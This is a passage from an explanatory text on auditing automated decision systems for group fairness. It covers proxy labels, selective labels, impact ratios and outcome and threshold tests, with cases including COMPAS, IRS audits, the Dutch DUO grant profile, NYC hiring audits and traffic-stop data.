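| Amazon | 9% | 13% | 12% | 7% |
| Apple | 24% | 24% | 24% | 14% |
| Google | 26% | 21% | 23% | 16% |
| IBM | 21% | 35% | 23% | 21% |

The gaps were consistent across systems for Chicano and Yakama speakers, but not for African American speakers, as the paper implies, since IBM's system had the same error rate for them as for white speakers. In many cases, the choice of system also mattered more than the speaker's group, since Amazon's worst result was better than Apple's best. Averages over broad groups can also hide differences within them. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes an earlier audit of four US dialects in which systems performed worst for women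 who spoke minority dialects.

Even with a perfect human transcript, the auditor has to decide what counts as a mistake and how much it matters. If someone says "I did not sign it", a system that drops "not" and a system that writes "this" for "it" both have a word error rate of 20%, but only the first reverses the meaning. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) compared word error rates with measures of whether a transcript preserves the meaning, and found that the measures of meaning exposed group differences that word error rates had missed.

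### Language models

Researchers can audit language models in the same way when the questions have known answers. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights on 15 question sets that together cover 63 languages. The researchers sorted the languages into five tiers by how well the web represents them. The average score rose from 42% in the lowest tier to 70% in the highest. Not every language had the same questions, so some of that gap could reflect harder tests. But the tiers stayed in the same order after the researchers standardized the scores within each question set.

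Researchers often reduce such results to a single measure of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every language has the same score. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that a uniformly weak model and a uniformly strong one both show "perfect parity" on such a measure. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions would score about 25% in every language and have no accuracy gap. In their results, two models showed less difference between the lower tiers on reasoning questions because they did badly in most languages. A labelled audit therefore needs to report each group's accuracy as well as the gap.

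Accuracy can also vary with who the user claims to be. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.3 the same questions under 18 stated user identities, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "high school". For each question, the model chose between a true answer and a plausible false one. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this, because the questions and right answers were the same for every identity. Chance may explain part of it, because 3.8% is the largest difference among 153 possible pairs of identities.

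Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell true from false answers using the model's internal activity. The classifier was 86–87% accurate whichever identity the user stated. They conclude that the stated identity changes which answer the model gives but not the knowledge encoded in it.

### When cost stands in for illness

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that an auditor or developer uses in place of the fact they want to know. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with serious health needs, but the developer built the software to predict the cost of each patient's care. The researchers had both health records and costs, so they could check the software's risk scores against each.

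| Patients with similar risk scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The software looked fair when measured against cost but not when measured against illness. A given score meant roughly the same spending for Black and white patients, but at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The software predicted the lower spending correctly and so ranked them as less in need.

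An auditor who compared selection rates might have wrongly concluded that the software favoured Black patients, who made up about 12% of the people in the study but nearly 18% of those automatically put forward. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the hospital replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those put forward would rise to 46.5%.

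The study's measure of health is also a proxy, because it counts only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients saw doctors less often, their records probably left out more illness, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one.

### When re-arrest stands in for reoffending

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare two labels, but courts rarely have a second record of who reoffends. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe both counted a defendant as reoffending only if police arrested that person again. ProPublica reported false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. In Northpointe's reply, 63% of the Black defendants flagged as higher risk were arrested again, compared with 59% of the white defendants flagged.

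If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, all of these figures could be wrong. Suppose that white defendants in ProPublica's data really reoffended as often as Black defendants did, and that police failed to catch 296 of them. The corrected figures depend on how COMPAS had scored those 296 people:

| | Black defendants, as recorded | White defendants, as recorded | White, if the 296 scored like those police caught | White, if all 296 scored low |
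|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 51% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 16% | 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 48% | 60% |
| Hit rate | 63% | 59% | 77% | 59% |

If the 296 had the same mix of scores as the white reoffenders whom police caught, ProPublica's gap in false positive rates would widen and Northpointe's defence would fail, because a high rating would be right far more often for white defendants. If all 296 had low scores, Northpointe's hit rates would not change and ProPublica's gap would shrink, but COMPAS would be missing 60% of white reoffenders. The arrest records don't show which case is closer to the truth.

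Wrongful arrests distort the results in another way. When police arrest an innocent person whom COMPAS had rated high risk, the arrest counts as a correct prediction.

The impossibility theorems don't settle the matter either, because they apply only when base rates differ, and the 51% and 39% base rates are also rates of re-arrest. In the example above, the true base rates are equal, so the error rates need not differ. Some researchers see labels this doubtful as a reason to require equal output rates instead.

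### Random checks as a source of labels

An agency can get better labels by investigating some people at random, as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does with tax returns. Its ordinary audits reveal underpaid tax only on returns it already had a reason to pick. Their results can also be unreliable labels, because the IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by mail and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Someone who didn't understand the letter can therefore look like someone who made a false claim. In the random audits, examiners go through nearly every line of the return.

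*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 of these random audits and records of about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the paper estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the disparity. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the disparity came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for this credit but received 43% of the audits (The Washington Times, 2023).

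This is an output disparity, and it could have arisen because Black claimants underreported more tax. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to check. They divided claimants of the credit into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported, and found higher audit rates for Black claimants in every group. Differences in the total tax underreported therefore can't explain the disparity.

They then simulated ways of choosing whom to audit. Targeting overclaimed tax credits, which is the stated aim of the main IRS programme for auditing these claimants, selected Black claimants at higher rates than others. Targeting the largest total of underreported tax selected them at lower rates.

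Suppose one taxpayer wrongly claims a child and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides business income and underpays by $9,000, of which only $2,000 is overclaimed credit. A system that looks for overclaimed credits would audit the first taxpayer, while one that looks for total underpayment would audit the second. In the random audits, Black claimants more often broke the rules on claiming children, while the people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

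Unlike re-arrest, both labels measure something real, and the choice between them is a matter of policy. Pursuing total underpayment would recover more money, but each audit would cost more. The choice of label doesn't fully explain the disparity, which was larger than differences in overclaimed credits would imply. The researchers suspect that the data the IRS uses to predict errors, such as child custody records, work less well for Black taxpayers. They had to test this on simulated models because the details of the IRS system are confidential.

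### What error rates leave undecided

A labelled audit can show which group bears more of each kind of error relative to the label, but not whether the label is right or how much harm an error does. The IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, so a mistaken audit can harm a poor family far more than a rich one. The poorer of two groups could therefore suffer more even if their error rates were identical.

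Someone also has to weigh missed identifications against false alarms. When Essex Police considered lowering its face recognition threshold from 55 to 51, the national police scientific adviser estimated that this would raise correct identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%. According to Essex Police, the adviser thought the gain was "not necessarily worth" the extra false alarms. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that other forces successfully pressed to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

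Equal accuracy wouldn't resolve the objection that the police shouldn't scan crowds at all, and it wouldn't make the watchlist fair. Even a camera that recognized everyone perfectly would lead officers most often to whichever groups the police had listed most. Essex Police does not routinely record the ethnicity of the people on its watchlists.

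## Audits that compare only output rates

Few agencies run random checks like those of the IRS, so many auditors have little more than a system's outputs. One of the best-documented cases is a Dutch system that scored students on how likely they were to be misusing a grant.

### The Dutch student-grant profile

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more to students who live away from their parents. In 2024 the difference was about €206 a month for vocational students and €165 for those in higher education. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple formula to look for students who claimed the higher amount but lived at home. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, the formula used the student's age, the distance between the student's and parents' addresses, and the type of education. Younger students and those living closer to their parents got more points.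 DUO then multiplied the score by 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the other vocational levels, 1 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.

Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. A student whose age and distance were worth 50 points would score 60 on the lowest vocational courses, which is high risk, but 40 at university, which is average.

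Caseworkers then chose whom to visit at home, mainly from the three highest risk categories. For example, they looked for students who lived with a relative and skipped those in student housing. After a visit or conversations with neighbours, DUO could reclaim the extra grant and impose a fine.

In June 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whose lawyers had contested DUO's decisions had a migration background. The education minister stopped the system and commissioned research, and Statistics Netherlands later supplied figures on where students and their parents were born. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reported that the formula labelled students with a non-European migration background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. Caseworkers picked students from this group for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students. Even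 among students the formula rated low risk, those with a non-European migration background were 1.8 times as likely to be picked, so the formula can't account for the whole disparity.

In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested the formula for demographic parity by comparing how often it labelled students in each group high-risk. They considered using whether each student was entitled to the grant instead, but DUO had reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in their data, about 1%. They also chose this test because European discrimination law is concerned with whether a practice disadvantages a group.

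The few existing labels were poor. DUO had mostly chosen whom to investigate by risk score and caseworkers' judgement, so its findings reveal little about the students it did not investigate. Many findings were also disputed. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud. More than 6,000 students appealed to DUO and one in five succeeded, while students won about a quarter of almost 1,500 court cases. An audit that treated DUO's findings as true would have counted some honest students as fraudsters.

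### A tool for missing group data

Holstege and colleagues didn't know individual students' migration backgrounds. They had only group-level figures, such as the share of vocational students of a given age and distance who had a non-European background. Many auditors don't have even those, partly because European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, so the researchers also tested a tool that looks for unequally treated groups without demographic data.

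The tool starts with all students in a single cluster. It finds the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most, splits it in two by grouping students with similar inputs, and repeats this until the clusters reach a minimum size. The researchers built the clusters from 80% of the data and used the other 20% to check that the differences were too large to be chance. For the 214,599 students whom the formula scored in 2014, the tool produced three clusters:

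| Cluster | Students | Typical members | High risk | Non-European migration background (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students, usually living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | Vocational students living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The researchers added the last column after running the tool, using the official totals, to check whether the clusters matched the group that DUO had disadvantaged. They did match, but the tool had sorted students by the same three inputs that the formula used, so its clusters mostly reproduced the formula's logic. It would have picked out vocational students living near home even if they had been no more likely than others to have a migration background. An auditor without the official totals would have had to work out what else those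 students had in common.

The clusters also understate the disparity. If the formula flagged both groups equally often within each cluster, the table would give high-risk rates of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.5. Erasmus Magazine reported a ratio of 2, though for a slightly different comparison.

The tool helps with missing group data, but not with missing labels. Holstege and colleagues note that it can work with any measure, including error rates. But to find a cluster with a high error rate, the auditor would still need to know which students had misused the grant.

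### What the DUO figures show about harm

The official figures show that the formula placed an unequal burden on students with a non-European migration background, although ethnicity was not an input. Distance and type of education were correlated with ethnicity and acted as proxies for it. An unannounced home visit is a burden even for a student it clears, and an auditor can measure how that burden is distributed across groups without knowing which students were honest.

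There was also no evidence that the burden was justified. DUO's developers chose the inputs based on experience and common sense, and DUO never evaluated the result. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, DUO already knew in 2010 that its staff mainly picked vocational students with names that didn't sound Dutch.

But the figures do not establish that the formula was wrong more often about one group. A student registered around the corner from their parents may really be more likely to live with them. If students with a non-European background lived near their parents more often and also misused the grant more often, the formula could have flagged twice as many of them with equal error rates. Nobody measured whether misuse differed between the groups, and Statistics Netherlands said that its figures could not show whether the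 inspections themselves were fair. After stopping the formula, the minister told DUO to choose students at random, which could eventually reveal how common misuse is in each group if the investigations are reliable. (Britain's benefits ministry published hit rates for its Universal Credit model as well as selection rates, which gives an auditor somewhat more to work with.)

The Dutch government apologized for indirect discrimination in March 2024, without waiting for an answer, and set aside €61 million for compensation. In October a court annulled one of DUO's decisions because a discriminatory profile had led DUO to investigate the student, and in November the minister announced that DUO would reverse every decision that relied on the profile. The remedy addressed how DUO had selected people, whether or not its accusations were right, so the students who got their money back presumably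 include some who really did live at home.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires comparisons of output rates for some hiring software. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to screen people for jobs or promotions. Mayuga (2025), the head of the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. An independent auditor must conduct the audit, and the employer must publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

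The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool screens 900 applicants:

| | Applicants | Advanced to interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 30/40 = 0.75 |

If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law doesn't require audits by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

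The audit requires no information about who could do the job. In this example, if exactly 200 of the men and 120 of the women were qualified, the tool may have made no mistakes. A ratio of 1.00 can also hide a serious problem. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only strong female candidates apply. The company then equalizes its acceptance rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 40 of the men and 80 of the women are qualified, and the company accepts 40 qualified people from each group. The impact ratio is 1.00, but the company has rejected half of the qualified women and none of the qualified men.

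The ratio also leaves out people who never applied. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that an employer who hires 50 of 100 men and one of two women gets a perfect score. They propose also comparing the applicants with the wider population, which would show how few of the applicants were women.

Many employers may not be doing the audits at all. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, because applicants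 then had no reason to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The law was still in force in August 2026, when Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described it alongside a newer Illinois law. Since January 2026, the Illinois law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned uses that discriminate.

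### The four-fifths rule

Readers of an impact ratio usually compare it with 0.8, the benchmark in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines. The invented tool above would fall below it. Federal agencies use this four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding when to look closer, and a ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination. The guidelines allow agencies to act on a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and to disregard a larger one if it is based on very few people.

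They need this flexibility because the ratio does not depend on sample size. If an employer hires five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.8 and the employer passes. If it hires one fewer woman, the ratio falls to 0.6. A large employer that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though chance would almost never produce a gap that size.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose screening software rejects 2% of men and 10% of women. Women are five times as likely as men to be rejected, but 92% as likely to pass (90/98). The choice of outcome matters most for systems that select a few people for something unpleasant, such as a fraud investigation, because nearly everyone in both groups avoids selection and the ratio of those shares is close to 1.

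### Why the law starts with rates

Under both American and European law, a difference in rates can begin a case but is not unlawful in itself. The law starts with rates mainly because most applicants could never bring a case if they first had to prove unequal error rates. A rejected applicant may be able to show that an employer hires fewer women, but the employer holds the records of how well its staff perform. Once an applicant shows a disparity, the employer has to justify the practice.

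The US doctrine of disparate impact makes an employer liable for a practice that falls more heavily on one group, even without intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to disparate impact, recounts the doctrine's history. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required employees to have a high school diploma or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black than white candidates, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

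Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The worker or applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. It isn't enough that a workforce is unbalanced, because the cause could lie elsewhere.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the other side can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparity that the employer refuses to adopt.

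The second step usually uses labels. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer can validate a selection procedure in three ways. It can show that scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work itself (such as a typing test for a typist), or that the test measures a trait important to the job. The first method is close to what Cleary did with test scores and college grades, and it requires performance records.

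But a validated test can be less accurate for one group than another. If scores predict performance well for men and poorly for women, they may still predict it fairly well for the staff as a whole. The employer could then meet the second step even though its test rejected capable women more often than capable men. Detecting this would require checking the predictions separately for each group.

EU law has a similar structure. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Holstege and colleagues cite a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. More than 80% of those workers were women, and the EU's Court of Justice found that the rule indirectly discriminated against women. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not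 an EU body, accepts only "very weighty reasons" as justification in race cases.

DUO's aim of preventing misuse was legitimate, but without an evaluation it could not show that its formula was appropriate for this, let alone necessary. Amnesty International objects that neither the government nor the Dutch data protection authority completed the justification test before calling the system discriminatory. This leaves other agencies unsure what evidence would be enough, and the ministry has said it wants to bring back risk-based checks.

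### US law since April 2025

The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible". According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*, the order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and pushed them to ask courts to lift past settlements. The order did not repeal Title VII, which only Congress can do.

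Agencies had more freedom under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money, because there the disparate impact doctrine existed only in their own regulations. The Justice Department removed it in December 2025 without public comment. The departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture, Labor and Education issued similar rules between May and July 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?* explains that private individuals have been unable to bring disparate impact cases under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision. Federal enforcement was therefore the main protection against disparate impact in these programmes, and these departments have given it up.

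In employment, the biggest change is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026, which declares the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better, partly because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had discriminated by doing so, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a case. The concern about pressure on employers has a statistical basis, since an employer can always improve its impact ratio by adjusting whom it selects, without making the test any better at identifying good workers.

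The opinion would require much less from employers at the second step, counting tests, background checks and similar requirements as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that a study of whether scores predict performance must meet 34 documentation requirements, which is a burden for a small firm. But under its alternative, an employer might not need any data on performance. DUO's reasoning, that students registered near their parents are more likely to live with them, would probably meet that standard without any home visits. A disparity could then go unexplained because nobody had to collect the labels that might explain it.

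The opinion borrows part of its argument from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case in which the Supreme Court limited liability to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It is unclear whether courts will extend this limit to employment. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, stresses that the opinion is only the executive branch's position. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. Courts have not abandoned disparate impact in other areas of law, either. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a mortgage lender's appeal against a jury verdict of disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). This left the verdict standing, although it doesn't mean that the Court agrees with it.

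The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its version of the 1978 guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and National Law Review reported that the agency aims to issue the final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. The federal personnel office had already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules in July. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reported that the EEOC also voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record.

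Output rates will still matter in court, because the new Title VI rules say that data on unequal outcomes can help prove intentional discrimination. Ogletree Deakins warns employers that a large disparity they can't explain could be used as evidence against them. But the data may become harder to find. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) describes a plan to stop requiring employers to keep records for measuring the impact of their selection procedures. In July 2026 the EEOC also voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers have counted their workers by sex, race and ethnicity since 1966. The agency argued that the reports are unnecessary for enforcing the law and may encourage discrimination, according to Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026). If both proposals take effect and employers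 stop collecting this information, auditors in many workplaces won't be able to compare even selection rates.

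## Audits where outcomes are known only for the people flagged

An agency that checks the people it flags learns how often the flags were right, which selection rates can't show. Police who search a car find out whether it contained drugs, and a caseworker who reviews a benefit claim decides whether to pay it. But the police don't learn what was in the cars they didn't search. Researchers call such records selective labels, because the decision to check someone determines whether their outcome is observed.

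Suppose investigators in the invented welfare office had checked only the flagged claims. They would have found 117 frauds among 144 flags in group A and 36 among 72 in group B. An auditor could then calculate hit rates of 81% and 50%, and wrong flags per claim of 27 in 400 (about 7%) and 36 in 400 (9%). The false positive rate instead divides wrong flags by honest claims only, and was 10% in both groups. To calculate that rate or the false negative rate, the auditor would need to know how many of the unchecked claims were fraudulent.

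### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test for discrimination, called the outcome test, that needs only these incomplete labels. Suppose a bank sets a higher bar for minority applicants than for white ones. Only exceptionally safe minority applicants then get loans, so they should repay more often than white borrowers do. In policing, a lower hit rate (the share of searches that find contraband) suggests discrimination, because a search is a burden, unlike a loan. If one group has a lower hit rate, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence.

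The outcome test is attractive because the auditor doesn't need to know what the officer saw. Comparing search rates can mislead if officers respond to something that no record contains. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of evasive behaviour. If evasive people really do carry weapons more often, and evasiveness is more common in one group, unbiased officers will search that group more. Becker reasoned that unbiased searches should still succeed equally often in each group.

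In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) applied the outcome test to American traffic stops, using records of more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. Officers searched 2.0% of the white drivers they stopped, 3.5% of Black drivers and 3.8% of Hispanic drivers. In the states that recorded the results, searches of white and Black drivers both found contraband 28% of the time, compared with 22% for Hispanic drivers. The test therefore suggests that officers applied a lower standard of evidence when searching Hispanic drivers, but not when searching Black drivers.

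### Infra-marginality

The outcome test can fail even with perfect records of every search. Pierson and colleagues imagine that every white driver has either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, that every Black driver has either a 5% or a 50% chance, and that officers can easily tell which drivers have the higher chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They therefore search only the white drivers with a 75% chance and the Black drivers with a 50% chance, so the hit rates are 75% and 50%. An auditor using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that officers were biased against Black drivers.

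The threshold is the point at which officers only just decide to search a driver. The hit rate is an average over everyone above that threshold, including people far above it, so it can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same, a problem known as infra-marginality.

Comparing hit rates can also hide discrimination. Suppose officers search white drivers who have at least a 20% chance of carrying contraband, but search Black drivers who have at least a 10% chance. If every white driver searched has a 30% chance, while half of the Black drivers searched have a 15% chance and half have a 45% chance, the hit rate is 30% for both groups.

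Looking at search rates as well doesn't always help. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, constructed two situations that produce identical records:

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share searched, in both situations | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate, in both situations | 39% | 44% |
| Search threshold in situation 1 | 30% | 35% |
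| Search threshold in situation 2 | 30% | 25% |

In both situations, officers search red drivers more often and find contraband on them less often, so both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers. That is correct in situation 1, but in situation 2 officers apply the lower search threshold to blue drivers. Guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart in situation 2, so officers search fewer of the innocent ones, and searches of blue drivers find contraband more often.

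### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues developed a test to estimate the thresholds themselves. It assumes that an officer reduces everything about a stop to the probability that the driver has contraband, and searches if that probability exceeds the department's threshold for drivers of that race. It also assumes that the probabilities for each race in each department follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 defined by its average and a measure of spread.

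Each combination of race and department then has three unknowns (the threshold, the average and the spread) but only two observations, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups in 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. To reduce the number of unknowns, the test builds each average from one number for the race and one for the department, and each spread the same way. This leaves 206 numbers to describe all the curves, plus 400 thresholds. In effect, the test assumes that differences in risk between groups are the same in every department, on a suitable scale.

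Simoiu and colleagues applied it to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

White and Black drivers had similar hit rates, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the hit rate suggested bias, but the estimated threshold was close to that for white drivers.

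In Raleigh, the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers, because searches of Black drivers found contraband more often (16% against 13%). The threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers at a lower likelihood of carrying contraband (6%) than white drivers (9%). Simoiu and colleagues think that officers more often saw contraband in plain view when they stopped Black drivers. Statewide, about half of such searches found contraband, so they could have raised the average for Black drivers even if officers searched many other Black drivers on little evidence.

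In the national data, Pierson and colleagues estimated thresholds of 20% for white drivers, 16% for Black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers. They caution that the test could mistakenly indicate discrimination if search policies vary within a jurisdiction. Officers might also accept a lower probability when they suspect a more serious crime, and might suspect such crimes more often in some groups.

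The findings also depend on the assumed shape of the curves. Simoiu and colleagues checked that random variation in officers' thresholds would not remove the gap in North Carolina, and their model closely reproduced the observed search and hit rates. But a close fit can't confirm the thresholds, because different thresholds can produce the same records. Sharad Goel, who helped develop the test, later acknowledged in a paper with Johann Gaebler that its estimates are sensitive to the model's exact form and aren't determined by the data alone.

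### When search rates and hit rates agree

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a simpler method. It proves that if officers search one group more often than another, and a smaller share of those searches finds contraband, they must be applying a lower threshold for searching that group. The proof assumes that one group's share of the drivers at each probability of carrying contraband either only rises or only falls as that probability increases.

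Under this condition, a single threshold for everyone would give the riskier group higher search and hit rates. Raising a group's threshold lowers its search rate and raises its hit rate. So if officers search group A more often than group B but have a lower hit rate for A, A's threshold must be lower. Otherwise, the records would show a lower search rate for A if it were the less risky group, or a higher hit rate if it were the riskier one.

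If both rates are higher for the same group, the test is inconclusive. A single threshold would produce that pattern if the group were riskier, but unequal thresholds could also produce it.

Situation 2 above shows what happens when the condition fails. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school applicants, criminal defendants and police stops. Selective labels also limited their check, since repayment, for example, was known only for people who got loans. They then applied the method to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

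### Britain's Universal Credit advances model

DWP has published both referral rates and hit rates, in relative form, for one of its fraud models. New Universal Credit claimants can ask for a repayable advance to cover their costs until the first regular payment. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to score these requests. If a score passes a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. The only legally protected characteristic the model uses is age, which is included because it can affect the size of the advance.

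DWP compared groups for the year to March 2025. In the table, R is how often the model referred a group's requests, and H is how often those referrals were correct, both relative to a comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | R: relative referral rate | H: relative hit rate | Relative unfounded referrals, if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16–24 | Ages 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| Ages 25–34 | Ages 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.0 |
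| Ages 45–54 | Ages 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Ages 55–65 | Ages 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The last column is not DWP's. It compares how many unfounded referrals each group received per request, and it requires an assumption because DWP published only ratios. If the comparison group has a referral rate r and a hit rate p, its unfounded referrals per request are r(1 − p). The other group's are Rr(1 − Hp). Dividing the second by the first removes r:

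relative unfounded referrals = R(1 − Hp) / (1 − p)

The value of 0.3 for p is illustrative, and the real value may differ between comparison groups. The choice hardly matters for nationality, since non-UK nationals received about 2.3 times as many unfounded referrals per request whether p is 0.1 or 0.5. It matters more for ages 55 to 65, where the ratio ranges from 2.9 to 4.0 over the same values. Whenever H is below 1, the ratio of unfounded referrals is larger than the ratio of all referrals.

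These figures are not ratios of false positive rates, which would also require each group's base rate. But non-UK nationals could have the lower false positive rate only if more than half of UK nationals' requests were fraudulent. DWP estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million of the £800 million it pays in advances, or 7.5%. So if caseworkers' decisions were right, the model flagged honest non-UK nationals considerably more often than honest UK nationals. The same argument applies to people aged 55 to 65.

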